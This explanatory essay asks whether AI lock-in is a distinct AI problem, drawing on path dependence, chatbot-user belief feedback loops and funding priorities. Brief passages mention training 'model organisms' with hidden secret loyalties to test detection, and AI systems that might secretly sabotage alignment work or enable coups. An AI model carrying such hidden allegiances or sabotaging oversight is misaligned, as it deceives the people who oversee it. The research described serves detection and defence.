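The process depends on increasing returns, where a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power, by contrast, gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out, so Arthur would expect it to share the market with its rivals. Under increasing returns, the worse technology can win. Arthur mentions that some early clocks, including one from 1433 in Florence's cathedral, had hands that ran anticlockwise, a convention that died out after about 1550.

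Arthur's theory of path dependence became standard for technology markets, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*. It partly fits AI, because a popular model earns its developer money to improve it and other companies build tools around it. But Arthur assumed that nobody owned the technologies and that people kept whatever they chose. Most AI models have owners who can cut prices to attract users, and someone who dislikes one chatbot can open another within a minute. The assumption that people keep what they chose fits a hospital that has rebuilt its record-keeping around one company's system much better.

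Even if one company won every customer, those customers would be locked in to a supplier but not to a set of values, because the developer could change how the model behaves in the next update.

### The keyboard and its critics

Paul David gave the theory its most famous example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes arranged his typewriter's keys in what became the QWERTY layout to stop the typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had only about 5,000 machines with this layout, and rival typewriters that could not jam soon offered a more sensible one. But people then learned to touch-type on QWERTY.

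David identified three conditions that together locked in the QWERTY layout. A typist's skill was useful only on a matching machine. Each layout became cheaper to use as more people adopted it. Retraining a typist was expensive, while changing the keys on a new machine was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's newer layout paid for itself within ten days.

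In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis replied that harmful lock-in is much rarer than such stories suggest. Some path dependence does no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left for life because of an early whim. Some leads to results that people regret but could not have foreseen. Liebowitz and Margolis count path dependence as a market failure only when people knew of a better option and could feasibly have reached it, or still could.

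Liebowitz and Margolis tested the theory on an example from Arthur in which the first adopter gets 10 from technology A or 4 from technology B, although B is better for everyone once more than 30 people use it. They argue that people who know this and expect many adopters will choose B. If only a few people know it, one of them can buy the rights to B, offer early users a discount and recover the money later. They compare this to two towns competing for businesses. With 100 businesses expected, the landowner in the worse town could profitably spend up to 1,450 to attract them, and the landowner in the better town up to 2,090.

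The argument about knowledge is weaker than the one about ownership. Everyone choosing B is a stable outcome, but so is everyone choosing A, because a person who chose B alone would get only 4. As in the stag hunt, people can know all the payoffs and still not know what the others will do. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) found that expectations about other people's choices can even make lock-in worse.

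Some historical evidence supports Liebowitz and Margolis. Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. RCA released a machine using the rival VHS format in the summer of 1977. It could record for four hours, enough for a football game, and VHS was outselling Betamax within months. Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute David's account of the keyboard, and Kay (2013) found in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* that the layout and its foreign variants were highly efficient for their original users' needs.

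These replies are much less convincing for values. Someone who notices that everyone is using a bad video format can make money by selling a better one, but there is no similar profit in persuading a society that slavery is wrong, and slaveholders will pay to keep it. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims of inferior lock-in in private markets, but acknowledged that less is known about what happens outside them.

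### Why politics may be more prone to it

The political scientist Paul Pierson, in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), extended the theory from markets to politics. He illustrates it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first draw moves the share of red balls from a half to either two thirds or one third. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, a single draw moves the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share always settles at a level that depends mostly on the early draws.

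Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to path dependence. Political action is usually collective, so what is worth doing depends on what others do. Laws and constitutions are hard to change, often by design. People in office can use their authority to gain more power. It is often unclear which policy caused which result, so voters and officials may not recognise a mistake.

All of this could happen when a government comes to rely on AI. An agency that uses an AI system to decide benefit claims will train its staff and write its rules around that system, and may never learn whether another system would have decided better. A ruler who uses AI to watch his opponents can use what he learns to stay in power and buy more AI. But Pierson's theory would also apply to an agency with paper files and a ruler with human informers, so AI looks like an amplifier so far.

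### Delegation and lost skill

A newer model adds something that Arthur left out. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes a range of ways to use AI, from testing every answer to accepting answers by default. The value of a way of working, *U*, depends on how many people, *n*, work the same way:

*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*

Here *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort needed to get them, and *r* is Arthur's bonus for each person who has made the same choice. In Arthur's model, a technology only becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Hila, by contrast, assumes that the quality of delegated work falls as more people delegate, because errors spread unnoticed and people lose the ability to spot them. In the equation, quality falls from the start, although Hila also writes that it may rise at first and fall only after a threshold.

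As an invented example, suppose each person in an office of 100 gets a payoff equal to the quality of their work divided by the effort it takes, plus 0.03 for each person who works the same way. Carefully checked work has a quality of 10 and takes an effort of 2. Delegated work takes an effort of 1, and its quality falls steadily from 9, when almost nobody delegates, to 4, when everyone does. If everyone checks, each person gets 5 + 3 = 8. The first person to delegate gets about 9, and each further person also gains by switching, however many already have. Once everyone delegates, each person gets 4 + 3 = 7, which is less than they started with, but anyone who went back to checking alone would get only about 5.

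The office is both in a prisoner's dilemma and locked in, which can also happen without AI. Commuters who switch from buses to cars slow traffic for everyone, and once the bus company cuts services for lack of passengers, nobody can easily switch back. Losing the skill to check is closer to a new problem, because people would need that skill to notice that the quality had fallen.

Hila offers no data, so the model shows how delegation lock-in could happen but not how common it is. Hila also describes two ways to avoid it, both ordinary remedies for a collective action problem: a stubborn minority may keep checking, or institutions may require people to disclose their AI use and record their sources.

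In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kim, Lee and colleagues use "AI lock-in" to mean a reliance on AI so heavy that people lose skills and cannot manage when the systems fail. They use scenarios to argue that this is already happening to individuals, societies and countries, and that a war or a break in service could make it much worse. Such dependence is serious, but it is much like modern cities' dependence on electricity, which does not stop residents from changing their minds about how to live.

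Mohamed Mabrok's *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) comes closer to describing the lock-in of ideas. Mabrok compares science to a walker in fog who always takes the steepest way down and may end up in a shallow valley, with a much deeper one beyond a ridge. Researchers get used to certain ways of thinking, their mathematics suits some questions better than others, and journals and funders reward work that builds on what already exists. Mabrok thinks AI could amplify this lock-in but could also help explore theories that people have neglected.

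One of his examples weakens the case that such lock-in lasts. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, proposed a theory of how wings produce lift in 1894. Cambridge's mathematicians dismissed it, partly because he was an outsider, while German engineers developed a similar theory and used it to design aircraft. The British eventually accepted the theory because it worked. Scientific ideas can be tested this way more often than moral ones can.

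### A loop between chatbots and their users

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of beliefs. Language models learn what people believe from what people write, repeat those beliefs to their users, and learn from what the users write next. The researchers suggest that this loop could make a population settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly shift.

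In their formal model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown number from their own imprecise measurements. They also consult an AI system, which forms its estimate partly by pooling theirs. A user tells the AI their estimate, the AI works it into its answer, and the user takes the answer as independent confirmation. The user then becomes more confident and tells the AI so, and the same evidence is counted again.

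Let *λ*₁ be the weight the AI gives each user's belief, and *λ*₂ the weight each user gives the AI's, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With *N* − 1 users, each trip round the loop multiplies the influence of old beliefs by (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂. If this number is 0.9, that influence fades and new measurements gradually correct the group. If it is 1.1, the influence grows about 117-fold in 50 trips while new measurements keep arriving at the same rate, so the group becomes ever more certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users, the number exceeds 1 when both weights are only slightly above 0.1. In 15 runs of the model at 1.1, the group settled on a false value every time.

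In this model, any value that is not exactly right counts as false. The error comes from chance in the earliest measurements, much as the winner in Arthur's model depends on who happens to choose first. Because the AI pools the measurements of many people whose errors are independent, the group may end up close to the truth. A prejudice that most users shared would not average out this way, but the model leaves out shared errors. It also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than people, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge could pull a society away from lock-in. They also acknowledge that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group.

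They then replaced the equations with conversations between language models. A hundred copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each started with an opinion taken from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority" played by the same model. They treated it as an expert, but it only summarised their own views. On all four topics, the group ended up near one end of the range of opinion. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired from the US Supreme Court earlier, the average opinion moved from about the middle to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

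The simulation shows that such a loop can produce agreement, but the simulated people were all the same model, so they may have agreed because they shared its leanings. *PRISM-X* (2026) compares how flattery develops in conversations with real and simulated users. With real users, more flattery from either side predicted more from the other side in the next turn. When simulated users flattered the model more, the model flattered them less. The result with real users supports the idea of a loop between people and chatbots, but the difference suggests that simulations can get the direction of the effect wrong.

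### What a year of real conversations showed

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over about a year on a website offering access to OpenAI's models. They extracted more than five million concepts and sorted them into a hierarchy, from broad groups down to specific concepts. Their main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

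To measure diversity, they took random pairs of concepts and found the smallest group that contained both. If the tree held a million concepts and the smallest group for a typical pair held a thousand, the score would be 0.5. It would be 1 if the concepts had nothing in common and 0 if they were all the same.

The researchers found that diversity fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with the cheaper GPT-3.5. They then looked at the three dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences on conversation change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on one of those dates would suggest that the new version contributed to it. On the main measure, the trend turned downward all three times. On another measure, it turned upward once, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

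The effects on individual users were small. The researchers followed up to 272 of the heaviest users and allowed for differences in language, date and habits. Diversity was lower after a version change on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Judging by the reported variances, the drop per new version was about a tenth of a standard deviation on three measures, including the main one, and less than half that on the others.

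Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might attract different conversations because it is better at certain tasks. The measure is also an imperfect guide to belief, because it counts the subjects people mention, not their views on them. Two users arguing for and against abortion would add the same concept. A drop in diversity could therefore mean people were discussing fewer subjects but disagreeing about them as much as before.

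Studies of smaller groups have also had mixed results. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) cites controlled studies in which AI made each person's work better or more original, but made different people's work more alike. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which networks of participants revised stories. AI-only networks lost diversity, but mixed networks of people and AI better balanced creativity and diversity. The paper also describes an experiment by Gaubert and colleagues that found early signs that opinions ended up less polarised in mixed networks.

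These results are compatible, since people may vary more than AI systems do and still become more alike when they all use the same system. Less polarisation is also hard to interpret, because it can mean either that people understand one another better or that their opinions have become more similar.

Research on social media suggests that the question may stay open for a long time. Qiu and colleagues point out that some randomised trials found that recommendation algorithms create echo chambers, other studies found the opposite, and reviews of the evidence have reached no firm conclusion.

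### What is new in the loop

The loop that Qiu and colleagues describe resembles an older idea in economics, the information cascade, rather than increasing returns in Arthur's sense. In a cascade, a diner picks the fuller of two restaurants, assuming that the people inside know something, when most of them chose it for the same reason. Similarly, a user who adopts the chatbot's opinion overestimates how much independent support it has. The user gains nothing from the fact that others share the opinion, whereas Arthur's adopters gain by following the crowd because the popular technology is worth more.

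Other parts of the loop are old too. Newspapers have long printed what their readers wanted to hear and then reported polls of those readers. But a single adviser that talks privately with millions of people, and whose successor learns from what they say, has no close precedent. *The social consequences of AI delegation* attributes the difference to the loop's speed, scale and opacity. Speed and scale make AI an amplifier, but opacity may affect the mechanism itself. If neither a user nor a developer can tell which of the user's opinions came from a chatbot, neither can avoid counting the same evidence twice.

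The remedy is also partly specific to AI. Qiu and colleagues note that current training methods treat people's feedback as something the model cannot influence. Developers could instead try to estimate how much of the feedback reflects the model's own earlier answers and give that part less weight. The history of keyboards and video recorders doesn't explain how to do this. The loop therefore fails the origin test, arguably passes the mechanism and remedy tests, and has not yet passed the size test.

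### From months to centuries

A decline in diversity over one year does not show that beliefs will stay fixed for centuries. If each new version lowered diversity by a tenth of a standard deviation and three came out every year, the fall after a century would be 30 standard deviations, which is absurd. The decline would have to level off, and a year of data cannot show where.

The formal model does not show that lock-in would be permanent either, because the lock-in would last only as long as people kept trusting the AI. Qiu and colleagues extend the model to cases in which trust changes over time, but only if trust always stays high enough to keep the echo growing. If a scandal permanently lowered the figure from 1.1 to 0.9, the old beliefs would gradually lose their influence and new measurements would correct them.

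Better evidence would first establish whether chatbots cause their users' opinions to converge. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for a random group of users, and point out that AI companies could run much larger trials. Researchers could then take the chatbot away, or replace it with one that had learned from different people. If the users' opinions spread out again within weeks, the chatbot had only a temporary influence. If their opinions stayed close together, this would look more like path dependence. Researchers could also test whether people whose opinions had converged responded less to new evidence than others did.

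To study longer periods, researchers would have to follow both people and models. A view might disappear from one model's answers, become rarer in what young people write, and then be rarer still in the answers of a model trained on their writing. If this happened over several generations of models, it would show that the narrowing could sustain itself. The study would also need a comparison group of people whom AI has hardly influenced. Such people are becoming harder to find, so researchers would have to record their views soon.

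Even a loop that had lasted for decades could end if a rival company offered a different adviser, or if young people stopped trusting the one their parents used. Finnveden and colleagues' argument for permanent lock-in relies on an institution powerful enough to prevent such disruptions. The evidence on today's chatbots doesn't show that they could prevent them.

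## How the classification changes what researchers and funders work on

A study that followed chatbot users for decades would need sociologists who can keep track of participants and engineers who can change a chatbot's answers. A funder will probably contact the engineers first if it regards lock-in as an AI problem, or the sociologists if it regards lock-in as a social problem.

How a problem is labelled affects who funds, reviews and supervises research on it. A foundation with separate programmes for AI and for democracy has to send each proposal to one of them. Journal editors choose reviewers from the field a paper appears to belong to, and students choose supervisors similarly. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, which introduces two mentors in a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists "Structural Risk and Societal Dynamics" as a research area beside "Misalignment Science".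 Someone who wants to study lock-in can apply there, but will learn different methods from those taught to a doctoral student in political science.

### What an extra million pounds would buy

Many people who fund work on AI risk compare problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness. The method comes from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to spend money and time. Scale is the good that a complete solution would do. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how much difference an extra pound makes to the resources already there. Multiplied together, they give the good done by an extra pound:

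(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase ÷ extra pounds)

Suppose a funder has £1 million and two options. One is general institutional reform, such as making legislatures quicker and harder to corrupt. The other is to develop ways of verifying agreements between AI developers. All the numbers here are invented, and they count only lives saved from AI catastrophes:

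| | Institutional reform | Verifying AI agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by complete success | 10 million | 2 million |
| Current yearly spending | £100 million | £10 million |
| Share of the problem solved by doubling the spending | 5% | 10% |
| Lives saved by an extra £1 million | 5,000 | 20,000 |

Complete reform would save five times as many lives as complete verification. The extra £1 million raises spending on reform by 1 per cent, which solves 0.05 per cent of that problem. It raises spending on verification by 10 per cent, which solves 1 per cent of that problem, so verification saves four times as many lives per pound.

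But better legislatures would help with more than AI. If the same reform did as much good against each of pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, financial crises and famine, the extra £1 million would save 30,000 lives, and reform would come out ahead. With these numbers, it does so whenever it helps equally with more than four risks. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse similarly recommend improving decision-making across government, partly because it would also help with problems nobody has thought of yet.

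The label can distort this calculation in two ways. The £100 million for reform comes from everyone who wants better institutions, whatever their reason. If a funder counts all of that money but counts only the lives saved from AI, reform looks worse than it is. The opposite mistake is to rename anti-corruption work "AI lock-in prevention", find that nobody else spends money under that name, and conclude that the work is neglected.

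Narrow work can have wider benefits too. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that privacy-preserving monitoring could help countries verify a ban on biological weapons. If such uses raised the value of complete success in verification from 2 million lives to 3 million, the two options would be equal again. Real estimates of tractability could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so a funder should not put much weight on a four-to-one lead.

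Scale also depends on how long the effects last. In a piece for Forethought, MacAskill responds to the view that the effects of most actions fade over time, with preventing human extinction as the main exception. He thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If no other species did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at about half. If both chances are one half, the region would stay empty only a quarter of the time. Someone who expected the replacements to be as good as humans should therefore value preventing extinction about 75 per cent less than they otherwise would. MacAskill argues that anyone who prefers a human future to those alternatives is already judging which civilisation would be better, and can make the same kind of judgement about lock-in.

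### Acting before a window closes

The work that does the most good overall may come too late to reduce AI risk. Suppose institutional reform takes ten years to work, but governments have to sign an AI agreement within three. Reform would then save nobody from an AI catastrophe in that period, but it could still save 25,000 lives by reducing the other five risks, which is more than verification would save. A funder that wants to do the most good might choose reform, while one set up to reduce AI risk should choose verification.

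MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an argument for leaving nearly everything except alignment until later. It holds that a misaligned superintelligence would take over, so the other problems would not matter, and that people could ask an aligned one to solve them. They accept this reasoning for some work. They see little point in searching for drugs by hand today if AI will soon do it much faster, and they think most preparation for nanotechnology can wait.

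MacAskill and Moorhouse think the argument for leaving problems to future AI fails when a problem arrives before the AI that could solve it. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to take over a country, and would then control any superintelligence built there. Some opportunities to influence the rules also close early. Countries are setting rules on autonomous weapons now, and those rules may last. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had gone almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate and politicians serve fixed terms, so faster thinking by AI may not speed up these processes much.

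Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose country A has an 80 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence first and country B has a 20 per cent chance, and that the winner would control everything. They could agree in advance to split the world's resources 80 to 20. If each country values resources at the square root of its share, the deal is worth 0.89 to A and 0.45 to B, while the expected value of competing without a deal is 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B. Both therefore gain by signing. Once A has won, it can keep everything, which is worth 1, and has no reason to offer B a share. The bargain still needs a way to hold A to its promise, which is the difficulty Amodei raised at Davos.

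These authors can argue for working on such problems now without classifying them as AI risks. They write that many of the challenges "are not 'about' AI", just as most of the challenges of the Industrial Revolution were not about steam engines. AI makes the challenges arrive faster and in a different order. The order matters because a weapon does more harm if it arrives before the defence against it.

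MacAskill's idea of escape velocity implies an even earlier deadline. A government could pass the point of no return long before anyone had the technology for permanent lock-in, and MacAskill thinks this may already be possible. He suggests that the founders of the United States might have done it, if their country wins the race to superintelligence and builds their values into the institutions that follow. But if the point of no return could have come in the eighteenth century, the idea does little to help funders date the deadline.

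### Waiting for a clearer view

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson would prioritize work on AI takeover and AI-enabled coups, which he considers urgent, and leave most gradual problems until they appear. One reason is that if everyone were losing power, everyone would have a very strong incentive to stop it. He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. Systems aligned enough to help with alignment would make their successors better aligned, and those successors would help more. If systems secretly sabotaged alignment work, that would be a takeover problem, which is already one of his priorities. He grants that there may be a third case, in which systems neither sabotage the work nor care about it.

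Olson's theory is a reason to doubt the argument about incentives, since groups often fail to act on a shared interest. That argument is stronger for the few dozen leaders Davidson has in mind than for millions of workers. A slow process can also have an early deadline for reversing it. Suppose people's power to resist starts at 100 and falls by 10 a year, while the power they would need to reverse the change starts at 10 and rises by 10 a year. After four and a half years they can no longer reverse it. If they take six years to agree that there is a problem, they have 40 and need 70.

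AI researchers may already be losing this kind of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested that they form a union and refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines, and warned that researchers would lose most of this influence once AI automated their work. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 acted together, but they made a request without threatening to stop work. AI now writes most of the leading companies' code, so a threat to stop work would probably carry less weight than it would have in 2025.

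In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson made a more general case for waiting. He argued that people who wait will know more about the problem and will have more to spend on it because they saved their resources. He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He also argued that a research field is worth building only shortly before someone needs it, and that useful safety work usually starts from a concrete design.

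He made an exception for sudden change. If human-level AI could arrive complete in any year, with an average wait of 200 years, it would have a 0.5% chance of arriving next year, which he thought high enough to justify doing something. But he expected plenty of warning, because most innovation happens through many small advances. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several.

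Recent progress has outpaced that forecast. General-purpose AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the leading companies' research. Hanson's view that progress comes in many steps has held up better, but the steps came quickly, so people had warnings and little time. His rule that a field should be built shortly before it is needed now supports building one. His preference for concrete designs also supports it, because researchers can test working systems that did not exist in 2019. The rule still favours waiting on questions where there is nothing to test, such as who should own distant star systems.

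The progress also weakens Davidson's case for delay. He wanted to wait partly because better AI could help with the work, and some of that help is now available. His remaining argument is that gradual problems will be easier to understand once they are further along.

A funder can prepare for a decision without making it yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. Otherwise each small advance might look too modest to act on. The parties would also have to agree on how to measure the trigger. Code is only part of a researcher's work, so a company whose AI writes most of its code could still say it had not automated half the labour. Hanson suggested tracking the automation of American jobs as a rough measure of progress in AI. By that measure, AI seemed to be making little progress in spring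 2026, when employment was still rising, even though AI companies were automating their own research.

### How one organisation chose

Formation Research began by defining lock-in risk broadly, as the chance that some feature of the world, usually a harmful part of human culture, stays fixed for a long time. The definition does not mention AI. Alfie Lamerton, who developed the idea with Adam Jones towards the end of his master's degree, gave North Korea under the Kim family as an example and kept a category for lock-in caused by people alone. But he expected most of the work to concern AI because he thought it would be the key technology.

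The organisation was tiny. The Manifund fundraising page *Minimising Lock-In Risk* records £4,000 in September 2024 from BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. Lamerton planned to run the project for a year and look for one more researcher if he reached his funding goal. An organisation of that size had little chance of reforming a government, but it could run an experiment on an AI model.

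In *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties*, Lamerton says that he then looked for important, tractable and neglected work, and tried projects lasting from a day to several months. Meanwhile, Davidson and his colleagues published their paper on AI-enabled coups, and Lamerton wrote a proposal for a six-week pilot project on secret loyalties, one of the coup methods in the paper. When he visited Forethought, its researchers said they were looking for someone to do technical work on secret loyalties, and he told them he had already started.

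The pilot grew into several months of work and produced what Lamerton describes as the first "model organisms" of secret loyalty. Researchers train these AI models to have a hidden allegiance to test whether their methods can detect it, much as biologists breed mice with a disease to study it. Formation Research plans to spend another 6 to 12 months on such models and on ways to detect and correct the loyalty. After that, it might audit systems for companies and governments, build auditing software, or work on technical ways to strengthen democracy.

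Lamerton credits the choice to both analysis and good timing. It resembles the pattern Arthur described, because a chance meeting early on led to expertise and collaborators that made the next project on the same subject easier. The subject was also becoming more popular. Since 2025, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours has ranked extreme power concentration as the second most pressing problem in the world. Formation Research was already working on AI, and MATS now describes it as working on lock-in and power concentration "from AI systems".

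The choice was sensible for a small team with technical skills. But selecting for tractable work tends to favour problems that a few people can test on a computer. Even a perfect test for secret loyalties would do nothing about a ruler whose AI systems obey him openly, or about lock-in that needs no AI. Lamerton's list of threats shows how the label affects which problems look neglected. He considers war between great powers a fairly well-studied human problem but a somewhat neglected AI problem, and says something similar about the decline of democracies.

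Other groups have kept a broader agenda. The Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague studies gradual disempowerment and how AI agents interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on cooperation, including AI tools that could help people reach and verify agreements. Both groups' subjects call for social science as well as computer science.

### Two earlier disputes

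Philosophers had a similar argument about computers. In *Is Computer Ethics Unique?* (1996), Walter Maner set out six levels of justification for a separate field of computer ethics, from making professionals behave responsibly to having enough new and altered problems to define a field. In the 1980s he had thought that problems computers merely aggravated deserved special status, but by 1996 he no longer did. On his later view, problems that AI only amplifies would not deserve special status either.

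Maner's test was whether a problem had a satisfactory analogy that did not involve computers, one that let people carry over their moral intuitions. One of his examples was a program that steals half a cent a month from each of 100,000 bank accounts. The thief makes $6,000 a year, but no victim loses enough to care about. Another was a hospital in Washington, DC, whose computers counted the days since 1 January 1900. On 19 September 1989 the count reached 32,768, one more than the computers could store, and the whole system failed. A car's odometer that runs out of digits is not a satisfactory analogy, because the car's brakes still work.

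Maner's example of computerised trading is less convincing. Analysts thought computers had accelerated, but not started, a fall in share prices in September 1986. Maner counted this as unique because anyone doing the calculations by hand would finish after the opportunity had passed. But the same facts also fit the view that computers had aggravated an old problem. A large enough change in speed can look like a change in kind, so the distinction he drew in 1996 was hard to maintain.

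The philosopher Herman Tavani found a gap in the argument, because a technology can have unique features without raising any unique ethical issue (summarised in a teaching text from WelTec, a New Zealand polytechnic). In *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues* (2001), Deborah Johnson asked whether computers needed a new ethics or only presented old issues in a new form. According to lecture notes from the University of Warwick, her answer was that computers create new variants of familiar kinds of ethical situation. Releasing a computer virus is new, but it is a way of causing harm, and people could not recognise it as wrong if it resembled nothing they already knew.

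Maner admitted that after twenty years computer ethics had not assembled a critical mass of core issues. The field grew anyway, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics* lists university courses, research professorships, research centres and journals among the results. Philosophers didn't have to agree on whether its problems were unique to build the field, though its growth doesn't prove that Maner was right. Johnson's answer was the most useful because it gives researchers reason to study both the familiar general problem and its new form.

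Lawyers had a similar dispute about the internet. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), the American judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference on internet law that its subject made no more sense than a "law of the horse". Legal cases involve horse sales, races and kicks, but he argued that students learn more from general courses on contracts and injuries than from studying cases about horses. He warned that lawyers who predicted the future of computers would probably be wrong, and said they had not yet settled how copyright applied to the photocopier. He advised them to develop sound general law on intellectual property and then apply it to computer networks.

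Lawrence Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied that lawyers could learn something about law in general by studying cyberspace. Shops can refuse to sell pornography to children because a child has trouble passing for an adult. The law relied on this fact without stating it. Website operators in the 1990s could not see who was requesting a page, so the same law did not work online. Lessig concluded that software design regulates behaviour alongside law, social norms and markets, and that governments could use it to regulate people without those people noticing. He acknowledged that governments had done this before, and that cyberspace differed only in degree in this respect.

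Law schools went on to teach internet law, so Easterbrook lost the argument about the curriculum. His advice to learn the general rules first and his warning about predictions are still good. Lessig showed that a special case can expose an assumption in the general rules, even when it differs only in degree. The argument about AI and human participation exposes a similar assumption in constitutions, which rely on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order.

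### Two ways to divide the work badly

If AI researchers claim these problems as their own, they may spend years rediscovering what social scientists already know, as de Neufville and Baum found in earlier work on collective action. Easterbrook warned that people who combine two fields they know little about risk what one of his mentors called "the cross-sterilization of ideas". Ignoring other fields can also lead to bad recommendations. Someone who thinks only about racing between AI developers might recommend merging all advanced AI development into one project, so that nobody has to cut corners. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that this could concentrate power, a danger familiar to people who study monopolies or one-party states.

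If AI researchers leave the problems to social scientists, some of the necessary work won't happen. A political scientist can explain why soldiers join coups but cannot search a model for a hidden loyalty. An expert on arms control can design an inspection scheme but may not know what an inspector could learn from a data centre. Social scientists might also wait for a long record of cases, like the one Ostrom had for Swiss pastures, and with AI there may not be time to build one.

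The second mistake is probably harder to correct. A team that has overlooked fifty years of research can read it or hire someone who has, but a team that needs a new way to inspect AI systems may have to spend years inventing one. This is a reason for funders concerned about AI to start with technical gaps that other funders are unlikely to fill. The case for new institutes to study cooperation or tyranny is weaker, because a grant to an existing department might achieve more.

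Many of the most important questions need expertise in both AI and older fields such as law. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI system should do if its makers tell it to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. The answer depends on how sure the system should be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses. Constitutional lawyers have studied disputed orders for centuries, but they have not had to turn their answer into a rule for training thousands of identical AI soldiers. Engineers can train a model to follow such a rule, but their technical expertise gives them no special authority to choose it.

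## How the classification changes public communication

In a democracy, voters have some say in what rules AI systems follow. Most of them learn about AI risks from campaigners, companies and politicians, who can describe the same facts in different ways. Suppose AI companies are cutting back on safety tests to release their models first. A campaigner could warn that AI may escape human control, that competition is making companies reckless, as it once did steamboat operators, or that a few executives are gambling with everyone's future. All three warnings could be true, but each suggests a different culprit and a different remedy.

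### Three ways to put it

The Statement on AI Risk, which hundreds of experts and executives signed in May 2023, is the best-known text that presents the problem as a danger of AI. It calls for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but doesn't explain how extinction might happen. David Krueger had suggested a one-sentence statement because more people could agree on it than on a long letter. He thought most of the danger was structural, but people who feared only rogue machines could sign the same statement.

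UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the statement in his October 2023 speech on AI, but he also called a complete loss of control one of the most unlikely cases and told people not to lose sleep over it for now.

The Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, described the problem differently in a longer overview of catastrophic risks. It wrote that many existential risks "could arise from AIs amplifying existing concerns". For example, inequality of power already exists, but AI could make it permanent under a regime that nobody could overthrow. The Center used the idea of amplification to warn about AI's dangers, whereas FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners, uses it to draw attention to society's own faults. In the guide, AI "turns up the volume" on biases that people already have.

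Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, discussed control of AI before a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that he wants nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". That principle rules out control by machines but doesn't specify which humans should be in charge, so a general who staged a coup with obedient AI soldiers would satisfy it. Burnham addressed this separately by saying that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future.

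The Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's position with that of President Trump, who posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Both men want a human in control, but they disagree about who that should be and who should be able to overrule that person. Burnham's predecessor addressed the question of power more directly in June, warning in the *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026* (2026) that removing all guardrails might leave wealth and power "concentrated in fewer hands".

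### What people already worry about

Many Americans already hold the fears behind these texts. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on an October poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, in which 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same about protecting workers. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, but most people in both parties supported human control and protection for workers.

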